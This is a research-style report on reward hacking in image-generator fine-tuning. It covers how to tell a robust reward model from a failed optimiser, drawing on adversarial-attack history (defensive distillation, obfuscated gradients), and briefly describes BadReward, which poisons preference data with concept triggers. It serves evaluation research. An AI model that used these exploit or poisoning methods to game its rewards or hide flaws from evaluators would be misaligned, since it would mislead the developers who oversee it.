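Pictures often improve before they deteriorate, so it may help to stop the optimiser in between. A hinge, a clipped reward or a squashing function would do this automatically by removing the gradient once a picture scores well enough. Developers can already use early stopping or penalise departures from the original model. They can also multiply the trained LoRA weights by a number below 1, which moves the model partway back to the original.

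In the toy example, training moves q and a along a straight line on which a is always four times q, and all four methods only change where on that line the model ends up. A cap or an early stop halts it sooner, scaling the weights moves it back, and a penalty proportional to q² + a² has its best point on the same line. A cap limits how far training optimizes the score but doesn't correct the score's flaws. Compared with a cap at p = 0.99, a cap at 0.9 halves both the artefact and the real improvement, and 94% of the gain still comes from the artefact.

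Real training paths curve, so the methods can differ in practice. Clark and colleagues compared early stopping, a penalty and LoRA scaling, but not a cap, by training on HPSv2 and testing on PickScore. LoRA scaling worked best. They don't explain why, but an early checkpoint may contain mostly what the model learns fastest, while a scaled-down final model keeps some of everything it learned. They also multiplied the LoRA weights by 0.75 to generate sample images from their model trained on three rewards. HPSv2 and PickScore are both CLIP models fine-tuned on human preferences, so they may share blind spots, which weakens the comparison.

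LoRA scaling and early stopping also take little compute to adjust, because one training run is enough to try every setting. Clark and colleagues point out that a penalty needs a new run for each strength. A cap would also need a new run for each height.

Unlike the other methods, a cap acts on each picture separately, so training concentrates on pictures that still score below it. This could help with difficult prompts, but an artefact that raises the score on one of them can spread through the shared weights to pictures that had already passed the cap.

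The height of the cap is also hard to choose, because the training score doesn't show where pictures start to get worse. Flow-GRPO with HPS-v2.1 and CLIP ended at the same HPS-v2.1 score as D²-Align (0.343), but its style coverage was 0.133, compared with 0.253 for D²-Align. A cap at 0.343 would have accepted both. Developers need an independent evaluator to choose a useful height, and they can use the same evaluator to choose a checkpoint directly, as *Diffusion-DRF* did with VBench-2.0.

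A penalty can be more selective than a cap, which removes the gradient from every high-scoring picture, including those whose scores are accurate. In *GARDO* (2025), a policy-gradient run without a penalty reached a high training reward but did poorly on diversity and on quality scores it hadn't trained on. *GARDO* then applied a strong penalty only to pictures whose reward was uncertain, as estimated with several reward models. This run learned as quickly as the first, with less reward hacking.

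Dividing rewards by their group's standard deviation, as Flow-GRPO does, can cancel the effect of bounding them. Zhu and colleagues do the same after scaling their rewards to between 0 and 1, so small differences near 1 count as much as large ones at lower scores.

In RewardDance's direct fine-tuning experiments, the yes-probability did slightly better than an unsquashed score, but this is only weak evidence that bounding the reward offers any protection. *Diffusion-DRF* suggests reward clipping to keep long runs stable but does not test it.

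## How can a robust reward model be told from a failed optimiser?

To tell a robust reward model from a failed optimiser, a developer has to search for higher scores again with methods that don't share the first optimiser's weaknesses, then have an independent evaluator judge the pictures. If the second search raises the score while the pictures get worse, the reward model was exploitable and the first optimiser failed to exploit it. Researchers who attack image classifiers have faced the same problem for a decade. They often judged a network robust because gradient-based attacks had failed, and stronger attacks later broke most of those networks. Their tests also work for reward fine-tuning, with some changes. The adapted tests below, and any figures without a named source, are this report's own.

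### A defence that hid the gradient

An adversarial example is a picture with changes that a person wouldn't notice but that make a classifier mislabel it. Attackers usually find one by following the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the pixels. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed a defence that cut the success rate of one such attack from 95% to under 0.5%.

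Their method, defensive distillation, saturates the classifier's last layer, a softmax that turns logits into probabilities just as the yes-probability head does. The developer trains a first network with its logits divided by a constant T, for example 100. A second network of the same size then learns to reproduce the first one's probabilities, with the same division. It learns very large logits to make up for the division, so when it is used without the division, one probability is practically 1 and the rest are practically 0. Papernot and colleagues found that the gradients had shrunk by a factor of 10³⁰ and gave this as the reason for the defence's success.

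*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that the defence also stopped a second attack, which takes a single step along the gradient. Carlini and Wagner broke the defence the same month in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016). They divided the logits by T again inside the attack, which restored the gradient, and made two other small changes. The defended network then gave 96.4% of handwritten digits a wrong label chosen by the attacker. The attack succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network, so the defended network was no harder to fool.

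Carlini and Wagner's longer study, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), traced the failure to the size of the logits, which distillation had raised from an average of 5.8 to 482. Most of the gradients were so small that they rounded to zero even in 32-bit arithmetic. An attack that targeted the logits directly succeeded every time.

The same study compared two attacks on an undefended digit classifier. Both used the same formula, but one applied it to probabilities and the other to logits. In one set-up, the probability version succeeded 80% of the time when aiming for the easiest wrong label and 18% when aiming for the hardest. The logit version always succeeded. A tester who used only the probability version could have mistaken an ordinary network for a fairly robust one.

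A reward based on logits still has to compare "yes" with the alternatives, as the log-odds do. If the reward were z_yes alone, training could raise z_yes and z_no together, which would improve the reward without making the answer "yes" any likelier. An older logit-based attack failed on distilled networks in a similar way, because it gave every logit equal weight, including those too low to affect the answer.

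Researchers soon accepted that defensive distillation had failed. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) takes as given that attackers can evade the defence, and links this failure to gradient masking.

### Obfuscated gradients

Defensive distillation was not an isolated case. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference. Seven of them relied on what the three researchers call obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They describe three kinds, and each has a counterpart in reward fine-tuning:

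- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because part of the computation has no derivative or is numerically unstable. A yes-probability that rounds to 1 has this effect.
- Stochastic gradients depend on random choices, so a single sample can mislead the optimiser. A reward model that crops the picture at random before scoring it would produce them.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very deep computations, such as a long sampling chain.

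PixelDefend, one of the seven defences, resembles a diffusion sampler. It cleans each picture by running it through a generative model before classification. Its developers thought an attack through the whole system was impractical, partly because the gradients would vanish, and reported 46% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 9% by running the cleaning step normally but computing the gradient as if that step had changed nothing. DRTune and the shortcut of Dou and colleagues simplify the backward pass in a similar way.

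The two remaining defences used adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples. One kept 47% accuracy under attack, and Athalye and colleagues found no sign that it obscured its gradients. A failed attack can therefore reflect real robustness.

The mistake has continued with a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere", which scores an image at several noisy resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) reproduced its good results against AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. The defence kept 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a common set of small pictures. They then found adversarial examples on a version that averaged the layers' predictions, tried them on the real defence, and averaged gradients over its random choices. With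 further tuning, the attack reduced accuracy to 11%.

Meaningful-looking gradients turned out to be poor evidence that the defence was robust. They had been one argument for it, because an attack that started from a blank image and aimed for "cat" produced cat-like features. A developer who sees sensible shapes in a reward model's pixel gradients should be equally cautious about concluding that the model is robust.

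### Warning signs and their limits

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing because the gradient is poor:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than attacks that take many steps.
- Attacks that don't use the network's gradient do better than attacks that do.
- An attack that may change the picture without limit still doesn't always succeed.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
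- Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate.

The third sign closely resembles a stalled reward curve. In *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) studied networks trained with added noise to protect private data. Earlier researchers had concluded that this private training made networks more robust. On some of the networks, an attack's success rate levelled off below 100% after about ten steps, but there was no such plateau on a second type of network. Boenisch and colleagues concluded that some settings of the private training had masked the gradients.

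Some masked networks show few of these signs. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) tested the published defence Feature Scatter, whose accuracy fell to zero, as it should, when the attack could change the input without limit. Within the usual limit, it kept 67.5% accuracy against a standard gradient attack but only 39% against AutoAttack. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2022) traces this subtler masking to label smoothing, which trains a network to be less than fully confident. In one experiment, more smoothing raised accuracy under attack from 0 to about 75% without making the network robust.

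A more direct check is to plant a weakness and see whether the attack finds it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, keep a network's features but replace its last layer so that every test picture is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then run the original attack on the altered network. If the attack finds nothing there, its failure on the real network is little evidence that the network is robust. The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed this test, and that of "Ensemble everything everywhere" passed it on only 60% of pictures.

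### Tests for a stalled reward

A developer can begin by logging the factors of the gradient separately for each picture. These include the slopes of the reward head and the reward-to-loss map, and the gradient's length at the picture, at the latent, after each sampling step and at the weights. The log should also include the raw score. In *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) attacked a classifier with 1,000 pictures and found that its confidence in the wrong label reached 100% after a few steps. The logits kept rising after that, which a chart of the confidence alone would not have shown.

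The length of a gradient doesn't show whether following it will raise the score by a useful amount. If the gradient at a picture has length g, moving the pixels a small distance d along it should raise the score by about d × g. A much smaller rise means that the gradient reflects only tiny, local fluctuations in the score. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) automates a related check, which compares the loss at a picture with the loss at 100 random points very close to it and raises a warning if the average difference is 10% or more.

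The next two tests are to restart the optimiser and then to train on the raw score. A restart clears Adam's record of past gradients, so if the reward climbs again, that record was at least part of the problem. Training on the raw score also requires a restart, because at p = 0.995 the slope of the raw score (the log-odds) is 201 times that of the probability. If Adam's averages had settled at the smaller gradients, switching without a restart could briefly make its steps more than six times their normal size, and the resulting damage could be mistaken for evidence against the raw score.

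Varying the truncation depth K, the learning rate and the clipping limit tests the optimiser without changing the reward model. Changing K alone made a clear difference in Clark and colleagues' HPSv2 runs. Loosening the penalty for leaving the original model tests whether this deliberate restraint capped the reward score. The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes a comparable curve of attack success against the size of the allowed change. Pintor and colleagues also warn about attacks that return their last result instead of their best. Similarly, a developer who keeps only the final checkpoint loses the best result if a fine-tuning run collapses late.

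#### Taking the generator apart

The developer can also keep the generator's weights fixed and optimise a single picture, first through its pixels, then through the latent x₀ and finally through the starting noise x_T. Optimising the latent brings in the decoder, and optimising the starting noise also brings in the sampler. If the raw score climbs easily until the sampler is involved, the sampling chain is probably losing the gradient. Dou and colleagues used their shortcut to address this problem when attacking an image classifier.

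A preference score has no equivalent of a 100% success rate, so the unlimited-change test needs another target, such as the score of a known high-scoring picture for the same prompt. An optimiser that can change every pixel of a low-scoring picture should be able to match that score. If it can't, the gradient is misleading, because a higher-scoring picture exists.

#### Searching without the gradient

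Best-of-N sampling draws N pictures for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. It uses only the order of the scores, so saturation doesn't affect it unless rounding creates ties. If the scores for a prompt follow a bell curve, the best of 16 pictures should score about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 64 about 2.3. A fine-tuning run that gains less than this does worse than drawing a few dozen pictures from the original generator. The test is much weaker as evidence of robustness, because if one picture in 10,000 contains an exploit, 64 draws will include one only 0.6% of the time.

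Policy-gradient training can go further than sampling because it makes high-scoring pictures more common. Finite differences, which estimate a slope by comparing two nearby points, can also go further. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, generate two pictures from the same starting noise, with a little extra randomness added during sampling. They subtract one picture from the other and multiply the result by the difference in reward. The product points from the worse picture to the better one, and they train every sampling step to move in that direction.

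Their experiments come close to separating the two halves of the gradient. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a mixture of PickScore and the probability of a "yes" answer, then used a benchmark they had not trained on to measure how well the images matched their prompts.

| Source of the training direction | Best prompt-match score |
|---|---|
| Finite differences between pairs of pictures | 84.25 |
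| The reward model's own gradient at the picture, applied to every sampling step | 83.73 |
| The same gradient, backpropagated through the sampling steps | 68.78 |

The reward model's gradient was about as useful as finite differences until it was backpropagated through the sampler, when it became less useful. This suggests that the optimiser failed because of the sampling chain rather than a flat score. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the benchmark isn't the training reward and other learning rates or clipping limits might have narrowed the gap.

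Finite differences don't fix saturation, however. Two pictures with log-odds of 2 and 3 differ by 0.072 in their probability of "yes", but at log-odds of 7 and 8 they differ by only 0.0006, and in bfloat16 both probabilities round to 1. McAllister and colleagues correct for how much the pictures differ, but not for how much their rewards differ. A developer who suspects a flat head should therefore use the raw score here too.

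Comparisons between these methods also need equal computing budgets. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) list uneven budgets among the reasons tests of adversarial attacks remain unreliable.

#### Planting an exploit

For reward fine-tuning, the test of Zimmermann and colleagues also requires that the generator be able to produce the planted exploit. One way to guarantee this is to train a separate set of LoRA weights on pictures with, say, a thin blue border. The developer then fits a new last layer to the reward model's features so that it favours blue borders, and adds the original squashing function and loss. Finally, the developer reruns the stalled fine-tuning set-up with this reward, starting from the original generator.

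If training doesn't find the border, it was too weak to show that the real reward model has no exploits. Finding the border shows that training can find at least one exploit that is about as hard to find. Zimmermann and colleagues measure this difficulty by running a random search on the altered network, and best-of-N sampling could measure it here.

#### Reading the results

The table lists the result that would point to each explanation. "At its limit" means that no picture within the generator's reach scores higher.

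| Test | Flat score | Failed optimiser | Generator at its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log each factor | The head or the loss has almost no slope | The head is steep, but the gradient is huge, tiny or erratic further back | The head is steep, and gradients at the weights cancel out across batches |
| Restart on the same reward | The raw score rises but the reward hardly moves | The reward climbs again | Neither moves |
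| Train on the raw score | It rises | It stays level, though another method raises it | It stays level with every method |
| Vary K, clipping and learning rate | Rewards end up equal, raw scores differ | Some settings score higher | Raw scores end up equal |
| Optimise one picture | Its raw score climbs while its reward stalls | Its raw score climbs until the sampler is involved | Changing pixels raises the raw score, but changing the starting noise doesn't |
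| Best-of-N from the original generator | The winners' raw scores vary, but their rewards barely do | The winners beat the trained generator's average | The winners score no higher than the trained generator |
| Finite differences or policy gradients on the raw score | It rises, as it does with direct training | It rises, but not with direct training | It doesn't rise |
| Planted exploit | Training finds it only with the raw score | Training misses it with either score | Training finds it |

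None of these tests measures whether the pictures are good, so when the generator can't raise the reward any further, an independent evaluator has to judge them. If people like the pictures, the reward model has been robust against this generator. Otherwise, training has fully exploited a flaw in the reward model, and the reward has reached a true maximum even though the model isn't robust.

Before paying for human ratings, a developer could do a rough check by comparing the generator's raw scores with those of well-liked photographs. Ozbulak and colleagues use a similar comparison to flag a picture as adversarial when its logit is far above those of genuine pictures in the same class. However, a good generator might legitimately score higher than the photographs.

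The scoring also needs checking. A bug in the first version of Zhang and colleagues' report let their attack change pictures ten times more than the rules allowed. They now save the finished pictures and test them with a separate script. The same check would catch a fine-tuning program that resizes or rounds pictures differently from the reward model's normal scoring code.

### A hypothetical run stuck at 0.995

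Suppose a developer fine-tunes a generator for 2,000 steps, using the probability of a "yes" answer as the reward. The average reward starts at 0.6, reaches 0.995 at step 800 and stays there.

An average p of 0.995 could come from two very different batches. Every picture might have that value, which is a raw score of 5.3, or 99% of the pictures might have p close to 1 while the other 1% are stuck at 0.5. In the second case, the problem is a few difficult prompts, which account for almost all the remaining slope. The individual raw scores distinguish the two cases, because in the first they are all close to 5.3.

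By then the slope of the head has fallen from 0.24 to 0.005, about 48-fold. If it fell suddenly at step 800, Adam's steps at the end of the run would be only about 4% of their earlier size. The developer restarts the optimiser and keeps the same reward. The raw score begins to rise, but the charted reward barely changes. If the head runs in bfloat16, the raw score stops near 6.2, where p rounds to 1 and the gradient becomes exactly zero.

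The developer now trains on the log-odds, starting from the checkpoint at 5.3, and the raw score climbs to 12. The reward model clearly hadn't stopped the search at 5.3. People who don't know which pictures are which then compare the two sets:

- If they prefer the earlier pictures, the flat head had been hiding an exploit, and the apparent robustness was gradient masking.
- If they prefer the later pictures, the flat head had been holding back real progress.
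- If they see no difference, the extra score reflects something they can't see or don't care about.

Suppose instead that the log-odds also stay at 5.3, and the developer samples 64 pictures per prompt from the stuck generator. If their raw scores have a standard deviation of 1, the best should score about 7.6. The generator can already make such pictures, so training could at least make them more common, and the optimiser has probably failed. Changing K or using finite differences may help. But if the generator has collapsed and makes the same picture from every starting noise, all 64 scores will be nearly equal, and the developer should repeat the search with the original generator.

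In the last case, every method ends near 5.3, even when it starts from the original generator, and the same set-up finds a planted exploit. The developer can then reasonably conclude that this generator can't get much higher with this amount of training. If people also like the pictures, the reward model has resisted exploitation, though only by this generator.

### Resistance that depends on the generator

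An attacker can usually change any pixel, but a generator can produce only some pictures. A reward model may therefore fail badly when someone optimises pixels directly and still work well in fine-tuning, because the generator can't produce the noise patterns that fool it. This resistance is real and useful for a developer who only wants to improve that generator, but it doesn't make the reward model robust in the sense security researchers use.

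Some weaknesses remain even when the pictures are restricted. Defense-GAN, another defence that Athalye and colleagues examined, replaces each incoming picture with the closest one a generative model can make. They found adversarial examples even among the generative model's own pictures. In practice the replacement was imperfect and spoiled many of these examples, but a second attack still succeeded 45% of the time. Fine-tuning also changes what a generator is likely to produce, as it did in Clark and colleagues' JPEG experiment.

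In adversarial attacks, the attacker chooses the optimiser, and Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't rely on attackers having little computing power. In fine-tuning, the developer chooses the optimiser and decides when to stop, so limited optimisation can keep a flawed reward model from doing harm. That protection disappears when someone reuses the reward model with a better optimiser or a more flexible generator.

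Success is also harder to define in fine-tuning than in an attack on a classifier. The attack changes a picture so little that the correct label stays the same, so any new label is an error. A fine-tuned generator may change the whole picture, and the new picture may deserve its higher score.

Some attacks target image scorers before fine-tuning begins. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes one called BadReward, in which attackers slip manipulated examples into the human-preference data that a reward model learns from. The attack doesn't follow a gradient through a finished model. ImageReward and a CLIP-based reward model showed almost no preference for the attackers' chosen concepts when trained on clean data, but training on manipulated data shifted their preferences. Each version of the attack links a concept to a trigger, so if the fine-tuning prompts never include the trigger, the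 reward could level off without revealing the weakness.

Developers have also tried to make the scorers harder to exploit. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a preference model trained on about 5 million votes on pictures from more than 100 generators. The model's developers randomly varied the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training pictures and added noise, so that the score would depend less on surface features. They still use a separate penalty for the kinds of reward hacking they have observed.

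*The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) describes an approach closer to adversarial training, in which the reward model learns during fine-tuning to rate reference images above the generator's latest ones. This makes a flat reward curve even harder to interpret, because the generator's images may be improving while the reward model becomes stricter. Scoring every checkpoint with a frozen copy of the original reward model would separate the two effects.

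## Has a stall been taken for robustness?

Researchers don't seem to have mistaken a stall for robustness outright. RewardDance comes closest, reporting that its large reward models kept a high reward variance during fine-tuning, "proving their resistance to hacking". That argument has gaps, but it doesn't rest on a stall, because the reward improved in every run the paper plots. Most other claims that a reward model or training method resists exploitation rest on measures not used in training. Calculations without a named source are this report's own.

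### RewardDance's argument

Wu and colleagues repeated their ReFL training of Seedream and Seedance with yes-probability reward models of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 26 billion parameters. They plotted the reward during each run and measured its variance over a sliding window of 1,000 iterations. In the plots, the band of fluctuation around the curve almost disappears late in training with the two smallest models but stays wide with the largest. They give no variance figures in the text.

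They take a narrow band as a sign of hacking, in which the generator has settled on uniform, high-scoring pictures and stopped exploring. They take a wide band as a sign that the pictures still vary from prompt to prompt. They also use variance to compare types of head. At 2 billion parameters, the yes-probability varied more during training than a conventional head's output, and its average grew more steadily, so they call it more robust.

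Wu and colleagues count early settling against a reward model. Someone who mistook a stall for robustness would do nearly the opposite and praise the two smallest models, because their runs settled first.

### What the variance can show

High variance does rule out some failures. A probability with average m can have a standard deviation of at most √(m(1 − m)), so if the standard deviation is 0.2, the average can't be above about 0.96. The generator therefore can't have pushed every picture to the top of the scale. It also can't have collapsed onto pictures that all score the same.

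A generator whose scores vary could still have collapsed within each prompt. If it makes only one picture per prompt, and these pictures score 0.9 on half the prompts and 0.5 on the rest, the standard deviation is 0.2. In RewardDance the score also depends on a reference picture that changes with the prompt, so even a generator that always made the same picture would get varying scores. High variance doesn't rule out a flat reward head either. If half the pictures have p = 0.01 and half have p = 0.99, the standard deviation is 0.49, close to the maximum, but the slope p(1 − p) is 0.0099 for all of them.

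A more serious problem is that weak optimisation also preserves variance. A generator trained with a learning rate of zero would keep all its initial variance and pass the test perfectly. Anything that degrades the gradient before it reaches the weights has the same effect to a lesser degree.

Variance is also hard to compare between reward models, because some spread their scores more widely than others. Suppose two models rank pictures identically, but one gives two pictures log-odds of −1 and 1 while the other gives them −2 and 2. The standard deviation of the yes-probability is 0.23 for the first model and 0.38 for the second. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) reports that CLIP and HPS-v2.1 each give very similar scores to different pictures made from the same prompt, so a narrow spread can come from the scorer and not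 from a collapsed generator. Comparing a yes-probability with the output of a conventional head is harder still, because that output has no fixed unit. Dividing each variance by its value for the original generator's pictures would help, but Wu and colleagues describe no such adjustment.

The narrow bands of the small models also have a second possible explanation. If the raw scores keep a standard deviation of 0.5 throughout training while their average rises from 0 to 4.6, the standard deviation of the yes-probability falls from about 0.12 to 0.006. The band on the chart then nearly disappears, even though the raw scores vary as much as before. In those runs, the head may have saturated without the generator collapsing. Plotting the log-odds would distinguish saturation from collapse.

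Collapse is also only one form of reward hacking. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists visual damage alongside collapse, including oversaturated colours, grid patterns and distorted shapes. A generator could add the same grid pattern to a varied set of pictures without narrowing the band.

### What people saw

The human ratings in RewardDance are much stronger evidence than the variance. For images, evaluators checked whether each picture showed the key elements of its prompt, and the scores below are out of 100. For video, they compared clips from the fine-tuned and original Seedance, and the table gives the fine-tuned model's share of wins minus its share of losses. The accuracy column shows how often each reward model agreed with human choices in public datasets unlike its training data.

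| Reward model | Accuracy | Seedream | FLUX.1-dev | Seedance (text to video) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74.1 | 67.0 | |
| 1 billion parameters | 69.1% | 74.9 | 70.7 | +28% |
| 2 billion | 69.6% | 75.3 | 72.4 | +32% |
| 4 billion | 71.9% | 79.5 | 72.2 | +41% |
| 8 billion | 71.9% | 81.6 | 73.0 | +45% |
| 26 billion | 80.9% | 84.8 | 73.6 | +49% |

Seedream improved with every increase in the size of the reward model, and so did Seedance, whether it generated from text or from a starting image. Seedream trained with RewardDance scored 0.79 on GenEval, an automated test of objects, counts, colours and positions, compared with 0.69 without it. The run with the 26-billion-parameter reward model can't have kept its variance merely because training barely changed the generator, since the generator gained 10.7 points with human raters.

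It is less clear that resistance to hacking produced the gain. The larger reward models were also more accurate on pictures they hadn't seen, and a more accurate reward model should train a better generator even if it is just as easy to exploit. Wu and colleagues also used the reward models without any fine-tuning, to choose the most promising of several sampling paths as Seedream generated a picture. The score rose from 74.1 to 75.1 with the smallest model and to 80.5 with the largest. This search doesn't use the reward's gradient and optimizes against the reward model much less strongly than training does, so greater accuracy alone probably explains a good part of the gain.

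The two smallest models, whose runs supposedly showed hacking, helped the generators less on this measure but didn't make them worse. Any harm they did was to something the raters weren't scoring, such as variety or visual style. The ratings could also miss such harm from the largest model, because raters judged its images by how well they matched the prompt. Wu and colleagues leave aesthetic quality to future work. Training with HPS-v2.1 made FLUX.1-dev's pictures less varied in style and colour, and a rating of prompt match alone could miss much of that kind of change.

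The ratings are good evidence that using larger reward models led to better generators in these runs. To show that the largest reward model resists hacking, the experimenters would have to keep training with each of several optimisers until the raw score stopped rising, and have people judge quality and variety along the way.

### A weak run that wasn't a robust reward

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer another improved reward in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*. They argue that popular scorers penalise detailed pictures because such pictures contain much that a short prompt doesn't mention. Their ICT score ("image-contained-text") measures how fully a picture covers its prompt, and their HP score ("high-preference") judges the picture without the prompt.

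The ICT score levels off by design. For ordinary pictures, its training labels are based on

min(CLIP similarity / θ, 1),

where θ is a threshold, and the best pictures simply get a label of 1. Once a picture covers the prompt, extra detail shouldn't change the score. To keep training going after that, Ba and colleagues multiply the two scores. The gradient of the product is HP · ∇ICT + ICT · ∇HP, so when ICT is flat, the second term still pushes the picture towards a higher HP score.

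They point out that ICT stays high and stable for pictures from strong generators, and take this as a sign that it doesn't punish detail. A flat score does count in a reward model's favour here, but the claim covers only how the model grades finished pictures, not whether it stays reliable under optimisation.

Their fine-tuning experiments include a run that someone could easily misread. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, which makes a picture in eight steps, with DRaFT-K at K = 3 for 3,000 iterations. With ImageReward as the reward, the pictures hardly changed. Ba and colleagues conclude that ImageReward struggles to improve such a capable generator, and blame its bias against detail. A less careful reader might have concluded that ImageReward is hard to exploit. Their own measurements rule that out:

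| Reward used in training | ImageReward score afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| ImageReward | 1.056 |
| HPSv2 | 1.065 |
| HP | 1.069 |
| PickScore | 1.106 |

Three generators that had not been trained on ImageReward scored higher on it than the one trained on it. Two of the gaps are small and have no error bars, but the PickScore run gained 50% more than the ImageReward run, so the ImageReward run had not reached the highest score available. ImageReward's linear head can't have flattened, so most likely the optimiser fell short. The learning rate was only 0.000005, a fortieth of the one in Clark and colleagues' large runs. Training also used FP16, which rounds gradients below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ to zero unless the software scales them up first.

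The PickScore run also gives reason to be cautious about ImageReward. It had the highest ImageReward score of all, even though its pictures had distorted styles and colours and its GenEval score fell from 0.69 to 0.66.

The HP run shows the opposite problem. Its HP score rose only from 0.777 to 0.779, but when ten annotators compared its pictures with the original generator's on 300 prompts, they preferred the new ones 70.9% of the time. The rise may be larger than it looks, because six quite different generators had average HP scores between 0.67 and 0.78. Someone who watched only the reward curve would have missed a clear improvement, and could have missed an exploit in the same way.

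In a run with plain CLIP similarity as the reward, the model's GenEval score fell to 0.13. Ba and colleagues call this a training collapse but don't report the model's final CLIP score, so the cause could be either reward exploitation or an unstable optimiser.

### Two equally accurate reward models

A comparison by Su and colleagues shows how much the strength of the search matters. They trained two reward models on the same human preferences. For one, they added pairs that show a single image with a correct and an incorrect caption, so that it had to learn to check counts, positions and colours. Both models predicted held-out human preferences with 66.3% accuracy.

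When the models were used to pick the best of up to 50 pictures, the one without the extra pairs did only slightly worse on GenEval, and not always. The difference became obvious only when each model served as the reward for training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement-learning method. GenEval accuracy fell from about 46% at iteration 10 to about 39% at iteration 50 with the model that lacked the extra pairs, but rose to 61.5% with the model that had them.

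The LAION aesthetic predictor gave both fine-tuned generators the same score, 6.42, so it would not have revealed the problem either. Su and colleagues say that their better model gives a more reliable signal, and their benchmarks support that for the 50 iterations they ran. They don't claim that it resists reward hacking. The decline with the ordinary model looks like exploitation, but confirming that would require a reward curve that rose while the GenEval score fell.

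### Claims about training methods

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 each claim that a training method reduces reward hacking, whatever the reward model. Their evidence is often better suited to the question than reward variance is, especially when they compare methods at the same reward. That comparison doesn't favour a method that does less damage only because it optimises less.

*Reward Score Matching* (2026) plots the reward against a direct measure of diversity among the generated images. At a given reward, its method kept at least as much diversity as the baseline. The paper also checks rewards that the method wasn't trained on, and concludes that the gains don't come from extra reward hacking.

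*The Image as Its Own Reward*, which keeps training the reward model alongside the generator, reports pairwise comparisons as well as scores. Its method won 72.6% of the comparisons on aesthetics when the reward was PickScore, and 77.6% on prompt match when the reward was for legible text.

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) takes gradients from a "flattened" reward model, meaning one that is smoothed rather than saturated. The method perturbs the reward model's inputs and weights to avoid regions where the score changes sharply, because reward models tend to be unreliable there. The paper's evidence is visual quality and scores from other reward models. But smoothing could also slow the optimiser, and slower training does less damage in a fixed number of steps, so this method too needs a comparison at equal reward.

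| Evidence for resistance | Where it appears | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A stalled gradient or flat reward curve | None of the papers here | Almost everything |
| Steady reward variance | Wu and colleagues | Weak optimisation, differences in scale, collapse within a prompt |
| Human ratings or pairwise wins | Wu and colleagues, Ba and colleagues, *The Image as Its Own Reward* | Qualities that nobody rated, and longer training |
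| Benchmarks or other reward models | Su and colleagues, *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* | Blind spots that the evaluator shares with the reward |
| Diversity at equal reward | *Reward Score Matching* | Rewards higher than those compared |

Secondhand summaries can make such claims sound stronger. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) states that the video reward model SoliReward "prevents reward hacking". No kind of evidence in the table could support a claim that general.

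### How common is the misreading?

The papers that founded direct reward fine-tuning did not mistake slow progress or poor results for robustness in the reward model. Prabhudesai and colleagues attributed weak results from short backpropagation to underfitting, a problem with the training method. Clark and colleagues suspected exploding gradients when long chains scored poorly, and they took collapse as evidence that the rewards were deficient.

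Later work mostly treats slow reward growth as a delay in reward hacking. According to *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), penalising divergence from the original model slows the rise in reward, and training on several rewards postpones hacking. Hacking can still occur with enough training, so the paper also recommends early stopping. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found hacking in every reward setting it tested. The generators learned to produce unrealistic artefacts that scored highly, and combining rewards only partly helped. If exploits are this common, their absence from a run is more likely due to a weak optimiser than to an unusually sound reward.

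No paper discussed here explicitly infers robustness from a stalled gradient, but the sample is small and unsystematic, so others may have done so. The error may also be more common in unpublished work, where a developer can choose a reward model because it "didn't get hacked" without writing down why. It is a real risk because papers on reward fine-tuning rarely report the slope of the reward head or the raw score. Without those, a reader can't tell whether the reward model withstood the search or its gradient became too small for the search to continue.
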